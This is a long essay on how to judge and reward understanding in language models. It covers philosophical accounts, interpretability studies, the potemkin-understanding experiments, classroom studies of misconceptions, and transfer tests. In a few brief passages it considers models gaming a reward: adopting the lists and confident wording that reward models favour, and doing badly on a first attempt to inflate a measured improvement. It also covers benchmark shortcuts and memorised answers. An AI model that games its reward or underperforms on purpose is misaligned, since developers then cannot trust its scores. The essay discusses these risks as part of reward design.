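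Block is much more permissive than Searle. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds work differently from ours, and he rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies. A language model that worked in some richer way could meet Block's standard, but for Searle, running a program would never be enough, however good the program was.

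### Four hard cases

Nobody can build Block's machine, but a small lookup table is easy to build. For the disease problem, which has three percentages, a table with the answer for every combination of whole-number values from 1 to 99 has 970,299 rows and would fit on a phone. It would correctly answer any what-if question that only changed the percentages to other values in the table. On the representation view, the table understands nothing, because each row stands alone and there is no model to adjust. Block would agree. The ability view has more trouble denying that the table understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham can reply that natural domains are never so small, and that the table fails as soon as the questions include a second test for people who were positive on the first. But they follow the pragmatist philosophers in holding that two concepts with the same practical consequences are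 the same concept, so they would have to accept that Block's full machine understood if someone built it.

Some experts cannot explain what they do. Chicken sexers can tell male from female chicks without being able to say how, which may be knowledge without understanding. But suppose a mechanic can repair engines she has never seen and predict what each change will do, yet can't put any of it into words. Grimm holds that understanding can be inarticulate, and on the representation view she clearly understands engines. On Hills's list she falls short because she can't explain in her own words, and a reward for explanations alone would give her nothing for the same reason. She is also a problem for Barman and colleagues, who think that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions as well.

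The opposite case is a student who can explain an idea but can't apply it. This case matters more here because a reward for fluent explanation reinforces exactly this behaviour. Hills and Wilkenfeld would both deny that the student understands. Barman and colleagues, however, allow that someone who can answer why-questions but not what-if questions may have a less sophisticated form of understanding. To keep memorised answers from counting as understanding, they recommend asking unusual why-questions, such as ones about contrasts that no textbook draws.

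The last case is a theory that is false but useful. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, but students who learn the model can see why a sealed can bursts in a fire. De Regt argues that if understanding required truth, much of past and present science would yield none. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* goes further, arguing that a representation doesn't have to be accurate, only usable for whatever purposes matter in the context. Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that understanding does require truth. A grader who checks each sentence for literal truth would mark down an explanation that uses the ideal gas model. A grader who asks what-if questions would give the model credit where it works, and could ask about very high pressures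 to test whether the student knows where it stops working.

### The argument for testing behaviour

The case for behavioural tests is that we already use them on people. Teachers judge what students understand from their exam answers and exercises, without inspecting their brains, and Barman and colleagues see no reason to judge machines differently. But exams work on people partly because examiners already know something about how people think. Block points out that common sense and cognitive psychology both count against the idea that humans look up stored replies. We can't assume the same of a machine. Block gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly using only their skill.

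Different mechanisms might produce understanding, so a machine shouldn't be judged to lack it just because it works differently from a brain. Block accepts this, but it doesn't follow that every mechanism would produce understanding. Searle denies that running a program could ever be enough.

The argument also needs a sample of questions to represent all the others. This is justified if the tester draws questions at random from the whole domain, but not if they come from a fixed, published set that the system has trained on, because the system may do far better on those than on the rest. Block suggests that a machine with a modest stock of stored conversations and some tricks might do as well in conversation as most people, who get bored and misread things.

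Finally, someone has to recognise a good answer. Zhang and colleagues define understanding as always relative to a "verifier", who decides which questions are relevant and judges the answers. A verifier who can't tell English from French might watch a model converse in French and conclude that it understands English. A more realistic risk, they warn, is that a model can fool people by imitating an expert's manner. Barman and colleagues raise a related worry about the student-teacher test of Krenn and colleagues, in which a referee could find teacher and student equally good because both are equally wrong.

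These objections limit what a behavioural test can show, but they don't make it worthless. Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that understanding is simply the ability to pass such a test. A reward designer needs only the weaker claim that passing a well-made test is good evidence of understanding. Block's machine doesn't refute that claim, because no real system could pass a well-made test by lookup alone.

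### Looking inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained model performs. If Block is right that the process matters, their findings are directly relevant to whether a model understands.

Beckmann and Queloz sort the evidence into three levels. At the lowest level, a model has an internal feature that responds to one thing under many descriptions. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had one for the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second level, the model connects such features into facts about the world and tracks changes in those facts. At the highest level, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

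The standard example of tracking is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a disc in the represented position, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the model was using its representation of the board, and the researchers were manipulating that representation much as Wilkenfeld describes.

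For the highest level, Beckmann and Queloz use an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer model to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Inside, the researchers found that it was treating numbers as rotations around a circle and scoring each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ roughly by

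$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each $k$ is a frequency, or how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With $a+b=126$ and $c=13$, the difference is 113, a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. With only $k=1$, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The model added up the cosines for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

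The memorising model and the later one both scored 100% on the training examples, so a reward based on those examples could not have distinguished them. Testing on unseen sums could distinguish them, but only late. Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network and found that the general method had formed before accuracy on unseen sums peaked. Accuracy then rose as training removed the memorised answers. Examining a network's internals can therefore reveal a general method that a test would miss, and it can also reveal when a high score comes from a shortcut.

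Models can use both an internal representation of a subject and simpler rules of thumb. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb were enough by then. Such a model may understand what it is doing when it answers some questions but not others.

This evidence is hard to turn into a reward. The clearest results come from small models with one narrow task, although specialised circuits have been found in much larger ones. Researchers also have to know what to look for. Simple methods of reading the board position from inside Othello-GPT failed when they looked for black and white discs, but worked when they looked for "mine" and "yours". Nobody can yet say what the right circuit for a topic such as opportunity cost would look like.

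### What each account accepts as evidence

Searle's account is no help in designing a reward. His room produces answers as good as a native speaker's, so no test of answers could detect what it lacks, and inspecting its workings would reveal only more of the program. The other accounts' criteria for understanding overlap considerably.

| Evidence | Understanding as abilities | Understanding as an adjustable model | Inner process, in Block's version |
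|---|---|---|---|
| A good explanation of a familiar case | Shows one ability among several | Weak, since it may be memorised | Weak, since it may be stored |
| Transfer and what-if questions | Central | Strong, if the change affects several parts of the problem | Strong, if the system can't have stored the answers |
| Predictions of new cases | Central | Good, though correlations may be enough | Good, on the same condition as transfer |
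| Finding errors in unfamiliar work | Shows a further ability | Good, if finding the error takes a model of the subject | Good, if the error is not a stock one |
| Teaching that improves a student's results | Shows an ability to explain, which some who understand lack | Indirect | Indirect, since the teacher may be passing on someone else's explanation |
| Inspection of the mechanism | Unnecessary | Direct, where researchers can do it | Direct, and can rule out a lookup table |

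A designer can therefore choose between tests without settling the philosophical dispute. On all three accounts, questions that change the problem in ways the system has not met are better evidence of understanding than another explanation of a familiar case. The mechanic example is a reason not to require an explanation every time, and the table with 970,299 rows is a reason to change more than the numbers in a problem.

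## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can often explain an idea without being able to apply it, and that exams written for people are a poor way to detect this.

### Why a short exam works on people

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, an exam needs only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question can expose it.

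To make this exact, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of texts for which

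$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Anyone who judges every text in $S$ correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers.

Suppose people only ever have three ideas of what a haiku is: the right one, the five-eight-five one, and "any poem with three lines". Only people with the right idea would reject a five-eight-five poem, so that single poem is a keystone set. Now suppose a system could have any interpretation at all. Even with only ten poems in the world, there would be $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to sort them into haikus and non-haikus. A correct answer about one poem rules out half of these, which leaves the right interpretation and 511 wrong ones.

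A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of a concept matches the correct one, $f^*$, on a keystone set but differs from it somewhere else. Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that models can have and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set that people can have. An exam made for people is valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, though it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

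The definition is very strict because a single wrong answer outside the keystone set counts as a failure. People would fail too if their careless slips counted. In practice, the important measure is how often a model misuses the concept after answering the keystone set correctly.

### What models did with concepts they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept. The researchers themselves graded the 224 definitions.

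The models then had to use the concepts. In classification, a model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra constraints, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example to make it qualify as an instance or no longer qualify, such as by filling a gap in a haiku.

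The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The potemkin rate, which is the rate of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

These figures are on different scales. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. Before doubling, that error rate was about 27.5%. The other two figures are plain error rates, so halving them would understate how often the models failed. One version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

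Undoing the doubling and averaging the seven models within each field gives these error rates:

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The worst result, 71%, may reflect the constraints in the prompts as much as the models' grasp of the concepts. For example, an outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The prompt for this concept asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and could also require every number in the table to be different. A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail by losing track of the numbers.

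Classifying psychological biases has a different problem, which is that the right answers are debatable. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists hired through a freelancing site labeled them by majority vote. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about his secretive girlfriend, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that others are more selfish than oneself. Some of the models' errors on this task may just be disagreements with a doubtful label.

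Other failures are hard to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong number, although any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct. It also explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to produce a rhyme when asked to use the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

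Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about using the concept. The average success rate was 0.19 when the model only had to give a definition and 0.40 when it also had to classify four examples correctly. They call this gain modest. Although the rate doubled, most models that passed the stricter test still failed the follow-up check.

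### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they then showed each model what it had written and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

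The score here was again twice the rate of disagreement. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, in 2%. Yet R1 had made many mistakes in the main experiment, including on 52% of the edits, so incoherence doesn't explain its errors well. R1 may have misunderstood the concepts in a consistent way, or the main tasks may have been harder for it than judging examples it had chosen itself.

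The last experiment needs no human labels beyond those in an existing test, MMLU. When a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It then grades those answers, along with versions in which it has planted a subtle error. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. On average, 31% of the grades did, which gives a rate of 0.62 when doubled as before.

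Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. When the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood either when it answered or when it graded. In their example, the model correctly said that people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Wrong answers that the model accepts aren't counted, so the true rate should be higher.

This reasoning assumes that every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, but a model may also fail to plant a real error and then correctly approve an answer that the experiment expects it to reject. A model that approves everything would score 1, regardless of what it understands. The two automated measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o contradicted itself far more than o3-mini on the 32 concepts but had the lower potemkin rate here, at 0.46 against 0.66, so at least one measure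 reflects something besides understanding.

### Do people do this too?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. That is plausible for the triangle, but less so for a Shakespearean sonnet, which many people could define but few could write on request. Classroom studies give better evidence of what passing an exam shows about people's understanding.

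*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. His class used a self-study programme in which pupils moved on by scoring at least 80% on each test, and he had moved on faster than most. But when Erlwanger asked him to write 2/10 as a decimal, he wrote 1.2. He added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point, so 5/10 was 1.5 and 400/400 was 8.00. He knew that this method made 4/11 and 11/4 equal, and it didn't bother him.

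Some of Benny's wrong rules gave right answers. To multiply or add decimals, he worked with whole numbers and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. He correctly got 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5, but he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. A test containing only multiplication could not have exposed the mistake.

Common misunderstandings in physics are so regular that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) could build a multiple-choice test around them in *Force Concept Inventory*. In one question, a truck collides with a car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but a student who can recite the law may still pick the answer in which the truck exerts more. Hestenes and colleagues report that conventional teaching does little to change students' everyday beliefs about force, whoever the teacher is. They argue that students get by through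 "rote memorization of isolated fragments".

Practice at solving problems doesn't necessarily lead to understanding the concepts behind them. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students could use the formulas without much trouble but still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved correlated only weakly with how well they understood the concepts. Since everyone had solved at least 300, the result can't show how much the first few hundred had helped. In *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics*, low-performing students watched a worked solution and then tried a similar calculation and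 a question about the ideas behind it. Success on the calculation did not correlate with understanding the ideas.

None of these studies compares defining a concept with using it, which is the comparison Mancoridis and colleagues made. They show that people can pass tests without understanding, so many real exams are not keystone sets even for people. But they support the claim that human mistakes are regular. Benny's rules were wrong in the same way every time, and Erlwanger notes that Benny did not change his answers under pressure. GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other about a third of the time. If the models fail in any way that people don't, it is probably through this inconsistency, which was much less common in the reasoning models.

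### Newer evidence

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues studied date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old. Work from 2026 still finds gaps between knowing a concept and using it, but their size varies widely with the model and the task.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether models can use what they know about other people's beliefs. For example, a story might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed can of food that has gone bad. One question asks whether she knows the food is bad, and another asks whether she will pay for it or complain. On a set of stories called SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time.

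Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 28.9% means the model was making a systematic mistake. Predicting that characters will act on facts only the reader knows would produce a score like this.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore did not come from a lack of relevant knowledge. Giving it an answered example raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues tested only three small open models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models. On another set of stories, the gap between recognising and applying was never more than 8.5 percentage points.

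The 2026 study *Scaffolding the Strategist* compares an older and a newer small model in a simulated market where sellers choose their locations. Under standard prompting, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but never carried it out. Across all 135 cases, it turned a correct description into correct action once. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one way of prompting it described the right strategy and carried it out equally often, 25.9% of the time. The study says that this closed the gap, but its table still lists a gap in 14.8% of cases. The rates apparently match because the model described the right strategy without following it in some cases and followed it without describing it in equally many others.

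In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in the game Minecraft. The models had to build circuits that lit lamps in a given pattern, working out details of the game's electrical system as they went. The best, Gemini-3-Pro, succeeded 26% of the time. Hints about what to investigate raised that to 52.5%, and a second AI agent that ran experiments and wrote up the findings raised it to 64%.

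Zhou and colleagues call the remaining 36 points the application gap. For Qwen2.5-72B, an older and weaker model, the gap was 57 points, and they conclude that it is shrinking rapidly for frontier models. A typical application failure was a circuit in which a component called a repeater faced the wrong way and cut off 24 of 32 lamps. But the gap covers every failure that the help didn't fix, including those caused by weak spatial reasoning or trouble keeping track of long tasks. No model solved any task at the hardest of the five levels, even with help. That level accounts for 20 points of every model's gap, which leaves 16 for Gemini-3-Pro and 37 for Qwen2.5-72B on the other tasks. Qwen2.5-72B's gap is therefore about 2.3 times Gemini-3-Pro's on those tasks, compared with 1.6 times overall.

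Giving a model the relevant knowledge tests more directly whether it can apply that knowledge. *KLEAR* (2026) does this with Korean questions that draw on the same knowledge but require different amounts of application. With the knowledge supplied, most of the eight models answered at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions correctly. Accuracy on the most demanding questions ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, so the gap between the two levels was small for the best model and large for the worst. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised every model's accuracy on the most demanding questions by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

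Newer models can also fail to use a definition properly when they are given it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6-terra on questions about contracts, which often define ordinary words in special ways. Supplying the contract's own definition corrected only about half of the model's initial errors. The researchers deliberately included many questions they expected to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

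*MalruleLib* (2026) tests models on wrong rules like Benny's. The models were much better at solving mathematics problems than at predicting the answers of a student with a particular misconception, and they applied the wrong rule unreliably even when the prompt stated it. This may be partly because training rewards models for correcting mistakes and not for reproducing them. Still, a tutor who couldn't use Benny's rule to get 1.2 would have trouble finding out what he had misunderstood.

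### A reward for explanations alone

Rewarding the models in the potemkin study for correct definitions would have taught them little, because they already got 94.2% right. If errors were independent, all eight definitions in a group would be right about 62% of the time. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares rewards within a group, so a model would learn nothing from those groups. Errors would probably cluster on the harder concepts, which would make such groups even more common. The models' generated examples were right 60% of the time, so if a developer rewarded correct examples instead, fewer than 2% of groups would be all right or all wrong, again assuming independent errors.

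Grading the definitions with a reward model would make their scores differ again, but that could be worse than identical scores. Eight correct definitions of Pareto optimality would get slightly different scores for reasons other than correctness. Some of the differences might reflect clarity, but others would reflect the lists and confident wording that reward models tend to favour, and training would teach the model being graded to use more of them.

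A reward for explanations can also miss ability that a model has. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge implicit in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with its answers to direct questions about grammar. In the best-resourced languages, the gap was 0.473 for a pretrained Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters and 0.070 for one with 27 billion. The smaller model's answers understate its grammatical ability, although some of the gap comes from its unfamiliarity with the question format.

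None of these studies trained a model to give better explanations and then measured whether it could use the concepts better. Such training might help, because the effect of Saxena and colleagues' reminder suggests that some models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, and practice at stating an idea before using it might partly fix that. But the evidence shows that a developer can't assume better explanations will bring better use, and has to measure use separately. *MalruleLib* suggests that worked examples may teach a model to apply a rule better than a description does.

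The self-consistency test needs no labels, but it has two weaknesses as a reward. A model that is consistently wrong about what counts as a haiku would pass every time, and a model could also raise its score by producing only the most obvious examples.

Benny's case shows that rewarding use has its own difficulty. His programme tested use by having an aide compare his answers with a key. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, which he agreed was like "a wild goose chase". A teacher who knows his rule for decimals can expose it at once by setting 0.3 + 0.4. Developers have no list of the wrong rules a model might learn, so they need to reward use across a wide range of questions, including simple ones that no examiner would think to ask a person.

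## Transfer: using what was learned on unfamiliar problems

Even a small change of task can expose a wrong idea, as when adding decimals exposed the one behind Benny's rule for multiplying them. How much a test of transfer reveals depends on what changes between the lesson and the test.

### What changes between lesson and test

Near transfer is the use of what was learned on a task much like the original, and far transfer is its use on a task that is not. Kaminske, in *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, places the two on a continuum from highly similar to highly dissimilar. But two tasks can be alike in one respect and different in another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of debate over whether far transfer happens made little progress because researchers kept comparing experiments that were "far" in different senses.

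They classify experiments along nine dimensions. Three concern content: the kind of skill learned, the change in performance that the experimenter looks for, and the demands on memory, such as whether someone tells the learner which idea to use. The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the medium. Dinsmore et al. (2014) give biology and botany as an example of fields that are close together, and science and art as an example of fields that are far apart.

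The disease problem can be moved to another field by making it about a spam filter. Suppose 2% of an office's incoming messages are spam, and the filter flags 95% of the spam and 3% of the good messages. Of 10,000 messages, it flags 190 of the 200 that are spam and 294 of the 9,800 that are not, so a flagged message has a 190/484 chance of being spam, or about 39%. Little else has changed, since the learner still has to find a fourth percentage from three given ones. The lookup table with 970,299 rows could provide the answer once somebody had worked out which percentage went in which column, but working that out is much of what a learner has to do to solve the problem.

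A courtroom example also changes the memory demands. A prosecutor says that the defendant's DNA matches a trace from the crime scene, that only one innocent person in 10,000 would match by chance, and that the chance of innocence is therefore one in 10,000. If a million other people could have left the trace, about 100 of them would match too, so without other evidence, the chance that the defendant left it is about 1 in 101. The jurors have to notice, without being asked to calculate anything, that the prosecutor has made the same mistake as the polished explanation of the disease test, and they have to ask how many other people could have left the trace. A student who could solve the spam problem might well miss the prosecutor's mistake.

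(Some AI researchers also say "transfer" when one model continues another's reasoning, which is closer to teaching.)

### Darts, rectangles and rays

In 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, with feedback, and then judge the areas of circles and triangles. The practice carried over very little, according to Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). This result counted against the belief, held by many educators of the time, that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general.

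Charles Judd's 1908 experiment, which Glessmer (2016) describes in *Refraction of light in water*, was more encouraging. Children practised throwing darts at an underwater target, and half of them also learned how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at the practice task, but when the depth of the water changed, the children who had learned about refraction did much better.

Refraction makes a target 40 cm underwater look about 30 cm down when seen from almost directly above, and a target at 20 cm look about 15 cm down. Children who have learned by trial and error to correct for the illusion at 40 cm will overcorrect at 20 cm, but children who know the principle have a reason to adjust. A reward based on the practice throws could not have distinguished the two groups.

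In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak studied transfer between much less similar problems. Their test was the psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength they also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. At lower strengths they harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

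Before seeing this problem, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that converge along different roads. Other students read a version in which the general splits his army in the same way to put on an impressive parade.

| Preparation for the radiation problem | Students | Gave the converging-rays solution, at least in part |
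|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Parade story, with a hint to use it | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story memorised among two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story memorised among two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |

The parade and fortress stories described the general's solution in almost the same words, but the parade story helped less, probably because the general's problem in it was less like the doctor's.

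The last two rows matter most here. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 details. But without a hint, 12 of the 15 students said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. Two of the three who succeeded gave only partial solutions and hadn't thought of using the stories either, so perhaps one student in 15 transferred the idea unprompted, though the groups were small. In a further experiment without the distracting stories, 43% of 37 students found the solution before a hint and 76% had found it by the end. Summarising this line of work, Pedone et al. (2001) report that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% with the story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

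In Catrambone and Holyoak's (1989) interpretation, solving the problem before a hint requires both noticing the analogy and applying it, while solving it after the hint requires only applying it.

People can also transfer a solution that doesn't fit the new problem. Gick and Holyoak asked other students to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the doctor's rays over time, which doesn't work because the healthy tissue on the path gets the same total dose as the tumour. Only three of the other 21 students suggested this.

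### Readiness to learn

Bransford and Schwartz object that such tests isolate people like a sequestered jury, allowing them one attempt with no books, colleagues or feedback. Outside examinations, an educated person who meets a new problem usually starts by finding things out. A one-shot test can't measure how well they do this, an ability Bransford and Schwartz call preparation for future learning.

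In one example, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save the bald eagle in their state. Both groups' plans were hopeless. No college student mentioned, for instance, that chicks can imprint on the people who feed them. The researchers then asked what the students would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and whether the threats to them have changed. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears later gave the task to school principals (*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, 2005). The principals' plans were mostly unworkable too, but they distrusted their own analogies and began looking things up online.

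A stronger test has to include some learning, because someone can ask a good question without learning from the answer. Schwartz and Martin ran such a test in 2004 with ninth-graders studying statistics. Some students tried to invent their own methods for comparing data, and others practised a method that a teacher had shown them. In a later transfer test, half of each group had a worked example among the questions. Among the students who got the example, those who had tried to invent methods did better. The two groups did equally well without it, so an ordinary test would have found no difference between the two ways of teaching.

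This doesn't establish that invention is the best way to teach. TIE, a publication for international schools, reports later research in which worked solutions generally taught students more, perhaps because some of those who invented poor solutions clung to them. The test design is useful whichever method teaches better. A developer could score a language model's attempt at a new problem, let the model read a reference page or try out an idea, then score a second attempt and reward the improvement. The developer would also need to check the first score, because a model could show more improvement by doing badly at first.

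### When is a problem unfamiliar to a model?

Gick and Holyoak asked their students whether they already knew the radiation problem and excluded the few who did. A language model was probably trained on many copies of the problem and its solution, so its correct answer may come from memory rather than transfer.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this difficulty in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Sometimes the exact test question is in the training data. Even when exact copies are removed, a model may piece an answer together from similar questions, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model can also find a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the questions that gives away the answer.

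Mitchell's remedy comes from research on animals and infants. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading facial expressions to know when to stop. Pfungst looked for situations in which arithmetic and the suspected trick would produce different answers. Researchers can do this for a model in several ways.

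The simplest test of transfer is to rewrite known problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K's word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when a question included an added clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Rewriting problems exposes memorised answers, but not a memorised method that the model applies whether or not it fits.

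A stronger test of transfer changes one of the problem's rules. In one kind of analogy puzzle, abc changes to abd and the solver has to make the matching change to pqrs. The usual answer is pqrt. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT-3 and later GPT models the same puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. If w comes straight after s, for example, the answer becomes pqrw. The models did substantially worse on these versions. People solved them about as well as the originals, which suggests that the new puzzles were not simply harder.

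Those models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. The methods are still useful for building new tests.

A tester can also use material written after a model's training data ends, such as a new mathematics competition. This guarantees that the model has not seen the exact questions, but they may still resemble old ones because competition setters reuse ideas. The guarantee also no longer holds once developers train the next model on newer text.

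The most thorough control is to invent a domain whose rules exist nowhere else, so the model has to work them out. François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. A rule might be to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 for private tests.

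In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved at least 84% of a hidden set of puzzles, and no entry did. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a different unpublished set, which it could not have memorised. The model was not held to the contest's limits on computing power, and its run cost nearly $5,000 a puzzle.

Mitchell's group then asked how such models were solving the puzzles. They gave o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler set of puzzles, ConceptARC, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models' grids were right, their stated rules matched the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of the models' rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. Many of these correct grids may be flawed positives like those Ding and colleagues found in mathematics.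 The evidence is indirect, because a model may state one rule and use another.

The format of the puzzles may also have allowed shortcuts. The models received each colour as a digit, with blue as 1 and red as 2, and digits have an order and a size that colours lack. An invented domain prevents models from reusing answers they have already seen, but it doesn't ensure that they solve the puzzles the way their designer intended.

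### Paying for success on variants

To turn transfer into a reward, a developer lets a model work on one version of a problem and then scores it on variants that it could not see while it was working. With $m$ hidden variants, the reward could be the share it gets right:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(v_j)=y_j^{*}\right]$$

Here $v_j$ is a variant of the original problem and $y_j^{*}$ is its correct answer. If the model writes an explanation of the original problem and the explanation stays in its context while it answers the variants, training will reinforce explanations that lead to correct answers.

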